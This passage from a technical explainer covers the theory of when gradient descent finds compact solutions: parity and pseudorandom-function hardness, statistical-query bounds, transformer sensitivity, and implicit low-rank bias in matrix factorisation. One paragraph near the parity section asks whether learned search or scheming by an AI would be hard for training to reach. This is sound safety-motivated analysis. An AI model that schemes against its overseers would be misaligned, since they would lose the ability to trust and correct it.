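A harder test used random circuits with five layers and 32 bits of input and output. Trained on 256 of the more than four billion possible inputs, the method came close to perfect accuracy on new inputs within a million steps. Elser and Lal estimate that even an ideal learner would need between 130 and 180 examples. An ordinary ReLU network trained by gradient descent showed no sign of approaching 100%, and a penalty that favours sparse weights didn't help. But the new method had an advantage, because its neurons could form only the kinds of gates that the random circuits contained.

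One step of the method takes about as much computation as a pass of gradient descent through the whole training set. The method works best with all the data at once, but this requires a copy of the network for every example, which Elser and Lal say is infeasible for many large datasets. They have no proof that the search finishes in a reasonable time. A general proof would be surprising, since the same method can express some of the hardest known search problems.

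Gradient descent did better on Rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. With the sparsity penalty, a network trained on 96 examples of a 16-cell version reached 100% test accuracy. The network first fitted the training data without becoming sparse, then the penalty fell slowly before the network learned the rule quite suddenly. When the task was to predict two steps ahead instead of one, the same method struggled to fit even the training data.

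## Parity and pseudorandom functions: compact targets that training provably misses

The training failures described so far come from experiments, so a better method might fix them, as a different activation function did for the Game of Life. But gradient descent provably fails on some compact targets. The standard example is parity over an unknown subset $S$ of the $n$ input bits. Each string's label is the parity of its bits in $S$, and the learner has to predict the labels of new strings after seeing random strings with their labels.

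The parity of a fixed subset $S$ of $n$ input bits is compact by several measures. It takes $n$ bits to specify the subset and at most $3(n-1)$ gates to compute the parity, not counting NOT gates. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the parity with $|S|+1$ hidden neurons and without very large weights.

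Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can also find the subset easily. For example, if there are three bits, and the labels of 110, 011 and 111 are 1, 1 and 0, then the last bit must be in $S$, because 110 and 111 differ only in that bit and have different labels. The last bit already accounts for the label of 011, so the middle bit isn't in $S$. The first bit must therefore be in $S$, because the label of 110 is 1. The method works for any number of bits $n$ and needs little more than $n$ examples. So gradient descent doesn't fail here for lack of data or because the network is too small.

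### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

The proof is easier if each bit is +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. The parity of $S$ is then the product of its bits:

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

Multiplying the parities of two different subsets gives another parity, because any bit in both subsets appears twice and cancels. For example, $x_1x_2$ times $x_2x_3$ is $x_1x_3$. On random inputs, the product of two different parities is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average is zero and the two parities are uncorrelated.

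Now let $f_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, and let the loss be half the squared error, averaged over all inputs. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L_S(w) = \mathbb{E}_x[f_w(x)\,\nabla f_w(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[\chi_S(x)\,\nabla f_w(x)]$$

Only the last term depends on the subset. For a single weight, that term is the correlation between the parity and a function $g(x)$, which measures how much the output for input $x$ changes when the weight changes. The $2^n$ parities are uncorrelated with one another, so they behave like perpendicular axes, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared correlations of $g$ with all of them add up to $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, the average of $g^2$. $g$ can correlate strongly with a few parities, but its average squared correlation across all of them is only $\mathbb{E}[g^2]/2^n$.

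Adding this up over all the weights gives a bound that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved for any large set of uncorrelated targets. For parities, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_S\big[\nabla L_S(w)\big] \le \frac{G(w)^2}{2^n}$$

The variance measures how much the gradient differs between subsets, and $G(w)^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared length of $\nabla f_w(x)$.

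With 30 bits, there are about 1.07 billion subsets, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than $G/32{,}768$, or 0.003% of $G$. If training estimates the gradient from a batch of $B$ random examples, the sampling error is very roughly $G/\sqrt{B}$, so it takes about a billion examples to make the error as small as the target-dependent part. That is also about the number of different 30-bit strings, so a learner with that many examples could almost fill in a lookup table.

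The bound holds for every architecture, however deep or wide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with $10n$ hidden ReLU neurons on random parities. On inputs of around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

### Statistical queries

The variance bound applies to one setting of the weights, but training passes through many. To cover a whole run, researchers use the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced. A learner in this model can request the average of some function of the input and label, but it never sees individual examples, and each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance $\tau$. The gradient is a list of such averages, one for each weight, so gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients fits the model.

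Most queries give almost no information about a parity. For example, the label agrees with the first bit exactly half the time unless $S$ contains only the first bit. In general, a query with values between −1 and 1 can have a correlation above $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ parities. For all the others, an answer that ignores the target is within the tolerance, so one query rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ subsets. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, ruling out nearly all of the subsets takes about $10^{24}$ queries. One gradient step on a network with a million weights amounts to a million queries, so training would take about $10^{18}$ steps. Kearns proved that no statistical-query learner can learn parities efficiently, meaning that the queries and precision needed grow faster than any polynomial in $n$.

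Gaussian elimination gets around this because it uses individual examples instead of averages, but it fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that the best known algorithm for noisy parity over large subsets takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time. Noise therefore seems to make parity hard for every method, not just gradient descent.

### A single known parity

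These arguments depend on the subset being unknown. The parity of all $n$ bits is one known function, so a learner designed for it could output it without any data. But ordinary networks have trouble learning this parity too.

Shoshani and Shamir proved that gradient descent fails to learn the parity of a large fixed subset S of the input bits, at least for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed starting weights, and a little random noise at each step. The gradient is exponentially small for almost every direction in which a neuron's weights can point, so training is little more than a random walk. On a scale where a constant output of zero scores 0 and a perfect network scores 1, the trained network almost certainly scores below $e^{-|S|/18}$, unless the network or the number of steps is exponentially large. The theorem's constants are loose, however. With 1,000 neurons,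 2,000 input bits, a standard deviation of 0.01 for the starting weights and noise, and a million steps, it covers only subsets of about 1,500 bits or more.

Whether gradient descent learns a parity also depends on the starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that if each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, a ReLU network can learn the parity of all $n$ bits in one step of gradient descent. With such weights, a neuron's weighted sum is $n$ minus twice the number of places where the input and the weights disagree. Whether the number of disagreements is odd or even depends on the parity of the input, so the weighted sum determines the input's parity. With starting weights drawn from a bell curve, noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps.

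Even the successful version doesn't reach the most compact network. The proof for ReLU uses on the order of $n^4$ hidden neurons. For 30 bits, that is about 810,000 neurons, ignoring a constant factor, although 31 would be enough.

### Functions that no efficient method can learn

If standard assumptions in cryptography are correct, there are also compact functions that no efficient method can learn from examples. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can reverse it on more than a negligible share of its outputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of cryptography relies on them. If one-way functions exist, cryptographers can use them to build pseudorandom functions. Each pseudorandom function has a secret key, without which no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin flips.

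No efficient learner can learn pseudorandom functions. Suppose one could predict such a function's output, a single bit, with 60% accuracy on new inputs. Then anyone could test whether a set of labels came from the function or from coin flips by training the learner on half of the labels and testing it on the rest. It would score about 60% if the labels came from the function and about 50% if they came from coin flips. But by definition, no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom function's outputs from coin flips, so no such learner exists.

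A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key can be described by those 128 bits and a fixed program, and a few hundred examples would almost certainly be enough in principle to determine the key. The compact solution, the function with that key, would predict every output correctly, but no method that runs in a feasible time would do better than guessing.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that a neural network of reasonable size can represent any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. If training always found the best-fitting network, it could therefore learn every such function, including the pseudorandom ones. They also cite a proof that finding the best weights is NP-hard for a network with just two hidden neurons, even if another network of the same shape produced the labels. A small solution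 is therefore not guaranteed to be easy to find, though this worst-case result doesn't show that typical data are hard.

### Parities of a few bits

Gradient descent can learn parities over small subsets. If the target uses only $k$ of the $n$ bits, there are far fewer possibilities, and the variance bound allows a much stronger signal:

| Possible targets | Number of subsets | Typical target-dependent part of the gradient, at most |
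|---|---|---|
| Any subset of 30 bits | 1,073,741,824 | $G/32{,}768$ |
| 4 of 30 bits | 27,405 | $G/166$ |
| 3 of 30 bits | 4,060 | $G/64$ |
| 2 of 30 bits | 435 | $G/21$ |

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network to compute the parity of $k$ bits in an $n$-bit input, with $k$ from two to four and $n$ up to 30. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in almost every setup learned the parity perfectly within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$, close to the limit for statistical queries, though it grew faster on larger problems.

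ReLU networks with only $k$ hidden neurons also learned the parity if the batches had at least 16 examples. $k$ is the fewest hidden neurons that can represent the parity when only the sign of the output counts. So for small subsets, gradient descent can reach a solution that is compact by neuron count.

Accuracy typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. Training gradually strengthens the weights on the relevant bits long before this visibly affects accuracy. Random search does not explain the sudden rise, because it would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did.

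### Learning one piece at a time

Some functions of many bits are easy to learn because their parts are useful on their own. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four bits hidden among $n$:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$$
$$h_2 = x_1x_2x_3x_4$$

SGD needs on the order of $n$ steps to learn $h_1$ and $n^3$ steps to learn $h_2$. With 100 bits, that is roughly a hundred steps against a million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The network can detect the term $x_1$ in $h_1$ without identifying any of the other bits. Once it responds to $x_1$, finding $x_2$ from the term $x_1x_2$ becomes much easier, and each later term in this "staircase" helps it find the next bit in the same way. For $h_2$, it has to find all four bits together.

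The leap of a function measures how large these stages are. It is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds when the function is written as a sum of parities, with the terms ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for $h_1$ and 4 for $h_2$. It is also 4 for $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$, because the last term adds four new bits.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, with rare exceptions, SGD on an ordinary fully connected network needs about $n^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps to learn a target that depends on a fixed number of bits. They proved a version of this for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD. In an experiment with 100 bits, 14 of which mattered, the loss fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of bits.

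Training finds $h_1$ much sooner than $h_2$, even though $h_1$ contains all of $h_2$ and takes longer to write down. A shorter description doesn't make a function easier to reach if the function's parts don't reduce the loss on their own.

Training data can also supply the missing stages. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits a parity into a tree of two-bit parities and at first includes the result of each one in the training data. Later in training, it replaces these results with blanks, so the network has to compute them internally to solve the same parity as before.

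### Networks that imitate other learning algorithms

The statistical-query limit applies when averaging hides the individual examples. SGD with small batches and precise arithmetic can do better. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD with one example per step can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. They designed a network that works like a computer, with some weights serving as memory and the rest of the network controlling what each update writes there. Each update then carries out part of the algorithm. The starting weights don't depend on the target function, and the method tolerates a small amount of noise.

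With even slight noise, gradient descent on the loss averaged over all inputs can't learn parities efficiently. Abbe and Sandon proved that for large enough $n$, it can't learn parities of $n$ bits in fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps, whatever the network or starting weights, as long as the network's size is polynomial in $n$ and the learning rate isn't enormous. For 300 bits, that is about a billion steps.

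For batches in between, the outcome depends on numerical precision. Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that a specially built network can imitate any efficient learner if the batch size $b$ is below $1/(8\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the size of the rounding steps in the gradient. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, SGD is no more powerful than statistical queries. With rounding steps of 1/1,024, for example, imitation is possible with batches of fewer than 128 examples, while the statistical-query limit applies to batches of many millions.

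Some neural networks can therefore learn parity by gradient descent, so any theorem that rules this out has to restrict the architecture, the starting weights, the batch size or the precision. But Abbe and Sandon's construction provides little evidence about ordinary networks, which start from random weights and have no learning algorithm built in. They also show that SGD can't learn parities when enough noise is added to the starting weights and updates. Even when a network successfully imitates a learning algorithm, it still contains the parts that run that algorithm after training, so it is far larger than a parity circuit. It also can't learn pseudorandom functions, because there is no efficient learning algorithm for it to imitate.

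### Why transformers find parity hard

A transformer can compute parity, but only with very finely tuned weights. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this using average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. Average sensitivity is $n$ for the parity of all $n$ bits, about $\sqrt{n}$ for a majority vote, and 1 for copying the first bit.

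When attention spreads evenly over a long string of $n$ bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only about $1/n$, but the parity output has to switch completely. Layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values, can magnify this small difference, but it also magnifies the effect of small errors in the weights.

Hahn and Rofin proved that for a sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity, even a tiny random change to the weights gives a mean squared error of about 1 on long enough strings. With labels of +1 and −1, that is as bad as always answering 0. Transformers that compute very sensitive functions therefore take up only a small volume in the space of weights. So although parity is compact by circuit size, few of the weight settings near a solution also work.

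In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the solutions for parity became sharper as the strings got longer, so small changes to the weights did more damage. This barely happened for the majority vote or for copying the first bit. Training still found parity in many runs, including 39 runs on 25-bit strings, in which sharpness rose steeply just as the loss fell. The theorem describes the loss around a solution, not the path of training, so it doesn't prove that training must fail. It also applies only in the limit of long strings and to transformers whose positions can attend in both directions, which most language models don't allow.

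The difficulty nearly disappears if the transformer can write down the running parity after each bit. Each new result then depends only on the previous one and the next bit, and sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, found a similar contrast for parity in an upper bound on prediction error, which grows exponentially with string length if the transformer answers directly but only linearly if it writes out the steps. The bound assumes that training finds a solution at least as flat, and with weights at least as small, as one they built by hand. In their tests, trained solutions were better than the hand-built one by a factor of roughly 100 on both measures, so a hand-built solution can make a function look harder to reach than it is.

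### No bad local minima, but very flat saddle points

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a target can be hard to learn without having many local minima where training gets stuck. The paper studies tree tensor networks, in which nodes arranged in a tree combine their inputs by multiplication and addition. These networks can represent parity as a tree of XORs, so by Kearns's theorem, gradient descent can't efficiently learn every parity they can represent.

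Its loss landscape is nevertheless "benign" in that, if the network can represent the target exactly, every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no other setting computes the same function with a smaller norm. Furman and colleagues checked this theorem with the proof assistant Lean. They also proved that every imperfect setting, minimum-norm or not, has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. The first theorem needs the norm condition, since they found a local minimum that violates it and is not global. But if training starts at a minimum-norm setting and takes infinitely small steps, every later setting is also minimum-norm.

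This doesn't contradict Kearns's theorem, because a downhill path can exist and still take far too long to follow. Furman and colleagues illustrate this with the parity of all $n$ bits and a network whose weights are all ½, so that it gives the same output for every input. This is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes but some direction still leads downhill. To pick up any trace of the parity, all $n/2$ nodes at the bottom of the tree and the one at the top have to start responding to their inputs together. If each changes only slightly, the combined effect is a product of $n/2+1$ small numbers. Within a small distance $r$ of the saddle point, the loss can therefore fall by at most

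$$C\,r^{\,n/2+1}$$

for some constant $C$. With 32 bits and $r = 0.1$, that is $10^{-17}$ times the constant. At an ordinary saddle point the loss falls in proportion to $r^2$, which is 0.01.

This saddle point is only a possible explanation for the difficulty of parity, because Furman and colleagues don't prove that training from a random start gets close to it. They prove that wherever the gradient is zero, except at a global minimum, the network has a weight tensor of less than full rank, so it is using only part of its capacity. Their results don't carry over to ordinary ReLU networks, which Safran and Shamir found can have bad local minima.

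### Do real tasks resemble parity?

Neural networks learn many practical tasks well, so those tasks can't all be like parity over a large subset. One likely difference is that practical tasks are less sensitive to small changes in the input. Changing one word in a film review rarely reverses its verdict, whereas flipping any relevant bit reverses a parity. Hahn and Rofin's theory suggests that transformers generalise well to the extent that real data have limited sensitivity. Partial solutions also often help with practical tasks. Learning to detect wheels, for example, makes a network better at recognising cars even if it can't yet detect windows.

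However, a task can contain a parity-like step among easier ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several pictures, each of a line sloping up or down, and trained it to output the parity of the slopes. When they trained it only on the final answer, learning slowed as they added pictures and eventually stopped, even with 20,000 steps. When they also trained it on the slope in each picture, it did much better after only 2,500 steps. Recognising the slopes was easy to learn, but the final answer gave the network almost no information about how to recognise them.

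The success of deep learning is also selective evidence, because people might never notice some of its failures. If a dataset contained a parity-like rule that no network had learned, the variation due to that rule would look like noise.

Hubinger and colleagues suspect that much of a search procedure has to exist before any of it helps. If so, search resembles a function with a large leap, though training data that include worked solutions might let gradient descent learn it in smaller stages. The parity theorems disprove the general premise that gradient descent finds whatever compact algorithm exists, but they don't determine whether search or scheming would be hard to learn in the same way.

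## Matrix factorisation: where low rank is provably reached and where it is not

Gradient descent provably finds some compact solutions when compactness means low rank, although it fails on large parities. A rank-1 matrix is like a multiplication table. Each row and each column has a number, and each entry is the product of its row's number and its column's number. A matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such matrices, so a large matrix of low rank can be written down with far fewer numbers than it has entries. Every matrix is a sum of perpendicular rank-1 matrices, whose sizes are its singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

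A common test is matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table, such as the ratings viewers would give to films they haven't seen. Suppose the top row is 2 and 4, and the bottom row is 3 and a missing entry. Any number fits the data, but only 6 gives a matrix of rank 1.

If gradient descent adjusts the entries directly, the missing one keeps its initial value, because it doesn't affect the loss. The outcome can be different if the table is written as a product of two matrices, $W = W_2W_1$, and gradient descent adjusts those instead. Such a product is a deep linear network, meaning a network without nonlinear functions between its layers. It can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't, but each weight affects several entries. If the hidden layer is wide enough, $W$ can have any rank, so any tendency towards low rank must come from training.

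### One singular value after another

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a linear network learns when the data determine the whole target matrix. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that the starting weights already line up with the target's rank-1 tables. The singular values then don't affect each other. For each target singular value $s$, a two-layer network has one weight $p$ in the first layer and one weight $q$ in the second, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s-pq)^2$. With infinitely small steps, a version of gradient descent known as gradient flow, the weights follow

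$$\tau \frac{dp}{dt} = q(s-pq), \qquad \tau \frac{dq}{dt} = p(s-pq)$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Let $a = pq$ be the singular value learned so far. By the product rule,

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = (p^2+q^2)(s-a)$$

If $p$ and $q$ start out equal, they stay equal, so $p^2+q^2 = 2a$ and

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs short of food. While $a$ is small, it grows at the rate $2s/\tau$, so the learned values that correspond to larger target singular values grow faster. For example, suppose the target has singular values 4 and 1, the learned values both start at 0.001, and $\tau$ is 1.

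| Time | Learned so far (target 4) | Learned so far (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 |

At time 2, the network has learned the larger value almost perfectly and has barely started on the smaller one, so its matrix is close to rank 1. Smaller initial values separate the stages more cleanly. If both values start at a millionth, they are 3.999 and 0.0004 at time 3. Between the two stages, training slows near a saddle point, where the network has learned one singular value but not the other.

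When Saxe and colleagues simulated training from small random weights, the results came close to these curves, even though such weights don't line up with the target. A network with a smooth nonlinear function behaved similarly on the same task, but they warn that the similarity probably depends on the task.

In this example, training ends at the target whatever its rank, because only one matrix fits the data. When entries are missing, many matrices fit, and the order of learning can determine which one training reaches. If one rank-1 matrix is enough to fit the known entries, the loss reaches zero before the network learns a second.

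### Training as a greedy search for low rank

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) tried to recover symmetric 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. Gradient descent on two factors recovered them well if it started near zero and took small steps, even with no limit on the rank. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that under these conditions it finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They proved this only for the case where the measurement matrices commute (the order of multiplication doesn't matter), gradient flow starts from a vanishingly small multiple of the identity matrix, and training reaches a perfect fit.

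*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) found that adding layers strengthens the tendency towards low rank. With $N$ layers that start out balanced in size, a singular value $\sigma$ changes at a rate proportional to $\sigma^{2-2/N}$. If the loss pulls equally on two singular values of 1 and 0.01, both move at the same speed with one layer, but the larger moves 100 times as fast with two layers, 464 times with three, and 1,000 times with four.

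In their experiments on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5, when few entries were known, networks with three or four layers filled in the missing entries much more accurately than networks with two. With more known entries, every depth did well. When entries were scarce, the networks also ended up with a larger nuclear norm than necessary but a lower effective rank, a smooth version of rank that hardly counts very small singular values. This was evidence against the nuclear-norm conjecture.

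Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, then disproved it. They compared gradient flow on a two-layer factorisation with a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start from the zero matrix and find the rank-1 table that lowers the loss fastest.
2. Add a tiny amount of it, then train at rank 1 until progress stops.
3. If a higher rank would still lower the loss, add a tiny amount of the table that now lowers it fastest, and train the whole matrix again.

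As the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient flow follows the same path as this procedure. The result covers symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues and losses that are smooth and bowl-shaped as a function of the product. At each stage, one table must lower the loss strictly faster than any other. Li and colleagues fully prove the result for the first stage, including that gradient flow ends at the rank-1 matrix if that matrix already fits the data. Their proof for the later stages relies on technical conditions that they expect to hold in typical cases but haven't proved.

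The counterexample is a 4 × 4 matrix with six known entries, each either 1 or 100. One matrix that matches these entries has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400. Gradient flow from an infinitesimally small initialisation instead reaches a rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

How small the starting weights must be depends on depth. Suppose a rank-1 matrix fits the data, but at the start the second-best rank-1 direction lowers the loss 90% as fast as the best one. If the product matrix starts at a millionth of the identity, the analysis by Li and colleagues implies, ignoring constant factors, a distance from rank 1 of roughly 0.25 with two layers and, under some extra conditions, roughly a millionth with three or more. Deeper networks also stay near zero for longer. By the same analysis, three layers take about 14 times as long as two to leave this starting point, and four layers take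 about 72 times as long as two.

A greedy search doesn't always find the lowest rank. Arora and colleagues constructed commuting measurements for which a network with three or more layers ends at a rank-2 matrix, with two 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, assuming again that training from a vanishingly small multiple of the identity reaches a perfect fit. Adding the same number between 0 and 1 to the two off-diagonal entries that share their rows and columns with the 1s preserves the fit. Since the measurements are weighted sums, adding exactly 1 must preserve it too, and the result is a square of four 1s, which has rank 1. So even a linear network can miss the most compact fit, although this starting point is more symmetrical than random weights.

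### When every norm grows

Li and colleagues' example rules out the nuclear norm, but training might still minimise some other norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled out all of them with a single 2 × 2 matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry $x$ is missing. All the usual norms of this matrix are smallest at $x = 0$, and every norm grows without limit as $x$ grows. The determinant is −1 whatever $x$ is, so every exact fit has rank 2. But a larger $x$ brings the matrix closer to rank 1. At $x = 0$ both singular values are 1, while at $x = 100$ they are about 100 and 0.01.

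Razin and Cohen proved that under gradient flow with balanced layers, the determinant of the product matrix never changes sign. With common random starts, it is positive half the time. In those runs, the product of the two diagonal entries must stay larger than the product of the other two. As the loss goes to zero, the product of the off-diagonal entries approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so the top-left entry, $x$, grows without bound. When the bottom-right entry is 0.01, for example, $x$ must be about 100 or more. As $x$ grows, the effective rank falls towards 1.

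This rules out the idea that gradient descent on a matrix factorisation always picks the fit with the smallest norm, for any choice of norm. It doesn't prove that gradient descent always minimises rank. The theorem doesn't cover runs that start with a negative determinant, and Razin and Cohen note that finding the lowest possible rank is computationally hard in the worst case. Low rank can also conflict with other measures of compactness, because filling the missing entry with 0 takes fewer bits than filling it with an ever larger number.

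### ReLU networks can miss a rank-1 fit

The tendency towards low rank can disappear once the network is nonlinear. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, studied a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, trained on two examples. For almost any pair of examples, a perfect fit with a rank-1 first layer exists. In this fit, the two neurons' weight vectors point in opposite directions, and each neuron responds to only one of the examples.

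Timor and colleagues proved that gradient flow from small weights doesn't find this rank-1 fit if the angle between the two inputs is between 90 and 180 degrees and the target outputs point along different lines. Whenever training reaches zero loss, the first layer has rank 2. Once a neuron responds to only one example, the gradient can only change its weights along the direction of that example's input. The inputs aren't exactly opposite, so the neurons' weight vectors don't end up exactly opposite either. Of 288 experimental runs, 79 reached negligible loss, and none of those had a first layer close to rank 1.

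They also proved a positive result for deep ReLU networks. Suppose a network with $k$ layers fits the data, and the norm of each layer is at most $B$. In the smallest-norm fit with $k'$ layers, where $k'$ is larger than $k$, the ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its norm averages at least

$$B^{-k/k'}$$

The ratio is 1 only for a rank-1 matrix. If a three-layer network with $B = 4$ fits the data, the average ratio across the layers of a 30-layer network is at least 0.87, so most layers must be close to rank 1. The theorem assumes a single output and suitably scaled data.

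This result describes the solution with the smallest norm, but nobody has proved that gradient descent finds it, even though weight decay favours small norms. For classification with common losses, earlier theorems show that the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of a related smallest-norm problem, which may not be the best solution.

### From saddle to saddle

Some nonlinear networks do learn in stages. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes how training from small weights can move from one saddle point to the next, with the network becoming more complex each time and the loss alternating between plateaus and sharp drops. Researchers have proved this for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data, including the sparse targets for which leap complexity predicts the waiting times. No proof yet covers the whole of training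 for deeper nonlinear networks. A 2026 paper by Zhang, Saxe and Latham, cited in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), attributes a simplicity bias in several architectures to these dynamics.

The stages also depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient flow with an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that makes every singular value of an update equally large. In a two-layer linear network, idealised Muon learns all the singular values at the same speed and avoids the saddle points. The time it takes to learn a singular value $s$ is proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, so it would learn a singular value of 1 in half the time it needs for a singular value of 4. Learning is faster, but training no longer passes through low-rank solutions first.

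### Noise that removes neurons

Random differences between batches can also move SGD into a smaller subnetwork, which it then can't leave. If all the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron are zero, their gradients are zero on every batch, so SGD can't change them. Two neurons with identical weights always get identical updates, so they keep acting as one.

Noise from training on batches can also pull a neuron's weights towards zero. When the weights are already close to zero, their gradient is roughly proportional to their size, so each batch multiplies them by some factor. Suppose half the batches multiply them by 1.5 and the other half by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so gradient descent on all the data would make the weights about 130 times larger in 100 steps. But two batches, one of each kind, multiply them by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 100 batches SGD typically shrinks them to about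 0.5% of their original size.

With a learning rate a tenth as large, the factors are 1.05 and 0.96. Their product is just above 1, so the neuron does not collapse. This kind of collapse therefore needs large enough steps and examples that push the neuron in opposite directions. Without weight decay, it also stops once the network fits every example perfectly, because the gradient is then zero on every batch.

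*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites one paper on how gradient noise attracts SGD towards simpler subnetworks and another on one-way jumps from high to low rank in linear networks with weight decay. But a smaller subnetwork isn't necessarily a compact solution. In the example, SGD removes the neuron even though the average gradient acts to keep it, so the network loses a part that would have lowered the loss.

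### Starting with large weights

The proofs of low rank assume that training starts near zero. Suppose instead that $p$ starts at 10 and $q$ at 0. To learn a singular value of 1, $q$ only has to rise to about 0.1, and $p$ changes by about 0.005%. Throughout training, $p^2+q^2$ is about 100, so the equation for $a$ becomes

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} \approx 100(s-a)$$

Every singular value now covers the same fraction of its remaining distance in a given time, so the larger ones are no longer learned first. If the first layer of a matrix-completion network starts at ten times the identity and the second at zero, training acts almost like gradient descent on the matrix entries directly. In the table with rows (2, 4) and (3, ?), the missing entry then stays close to 0 instead of moving towards 6.

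Researchers call this lazy training. In a nonlinear network, it means the hidden layers keep their initial random features almost unchanged, and training mostly changes how the network combines them. Li and colleagues note that large starting weights can cause lazy training and reduce test accuracy. So we can't assume that a result about vanishingly small starting weights holds for the ones people use in practice, which may lie between the two extremes.

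### Why the proofs don't cover general algorithms

A linear network is unusually easy to build in pieces. In the setting of Saxe and colleagues, learning a singular value $s$ lowers the loss by $s^2/2$ whether or not the network has learned the others. The parts of an algorithm often lower the loss only when the other parts are in place. For example, half of a large parity circuit doesn't lower the loss at all, and half of a search procedure may not either.

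Matrix factorisation also has a much simpler loss surface than a ReLU network. Li and colleagues proved that when a symmetric two-layer factorisation allows every rank and the loss is convex in the product, every point with zero gradient is either a global minimum or a saddle point with a direction that curves downhill. Gradient flow from a random start almost never ends at such a saddle point. Safran and Shamir found that ReLU networks can have bad local minima. The singular values of a ReLU network's layers also don't evolve separately, because the set of active neurons differs between inputs and changes during training.

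Even a proof that training always minimises rank would not show that it finds the shortest program or the smallest circuit. A rank-1 matrix of random numbers, for example, has no short description. An algorithm with loops and conditions has no single matrix whose rank measures its size. To extend the proof to such algorithms, someone would first have to find a quantity that grows in small steps as training builds them.

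Li and colleagues leave it to future work to find a counterpart of greedy low-rank learning for deep neural networks. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describing staged learning exactly in the nonlinear networks used in practice is still an open problem. How the learning coefficient changes from stage to stage is also an open problem, even in linear networks.

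## Modular addition: a compact algorithm that training does find

Modular addition is addition on a circle, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 is 3. Modulo 113, the numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. Small networks trained from random weights can learn a compact algorithm for this task. Unlike the low-rank solutions of matrix factorisation, this solution is recognisably an algorithm, with several steps that depend on each other.

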